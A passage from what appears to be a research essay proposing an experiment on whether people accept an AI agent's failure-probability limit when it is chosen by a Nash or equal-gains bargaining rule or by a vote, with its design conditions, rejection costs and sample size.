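None of these studies asked people to accept a safety specification computed by a bargaining rule. An experiment could do this by exposing participants to a small but real risk. Suppose an AI agent performs a task that earns money for half the members of a group, but if it fails, each member of the other half loses £10 of the money they have already received. The specification limits the probability of failure. A looser limit lets the agent earn more for the first half but makes the second half more likely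 to lose money.

Participants would privately score several limits, and the experimenters would calculate the Nash and equal-gains choices and also hold a vote. Three comparisons would then separate the questions:

- Where the Nash solution and the vote select the same limit, the experimenters tell some groups that the formula chose it and others that the vote did. Both statements are true, so any difference in acceptance comes from the procedure.
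- Where the Nash and equal-gains solutions select different limits, chance decides which one a group gets, and everyone hears only that a formula chose it. Any difference then comes from the result.
- Some groups learn that one side's scores are twice as large because of a different questionnaire, and others that this side really has twice as much money at stake. If people care about the reason, they should favour the Nash choice more often in the first case.

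Participants should have to pay something to reject the limit, perhaps £2, so that they don't object merely because it's free. The experiment should also state the fallback, for instance that the agent doesn't run and nobody earns or loses anything. It would need about 350 people in each condition to reliably detect a rise in acceptance from 60 to 70 per cent, far more than any of the studies of algorithmic division above had.

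Participants should also say whether they would use the same rule again, both before they learn which side they are on and after they see the result. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats transparency and outcome control as two ways to make algorithmic decisions fairer, so some groups could see the full calculation and others could adjust the result by mutual agreement. If the losing side pays £2 to reject its limit but would still choose the same rule for the next round, it has accepted the procedure but not the result. If it changes its mind about the rule only after losing, its earlier support is probably weak evidence that it accepted the procedure.
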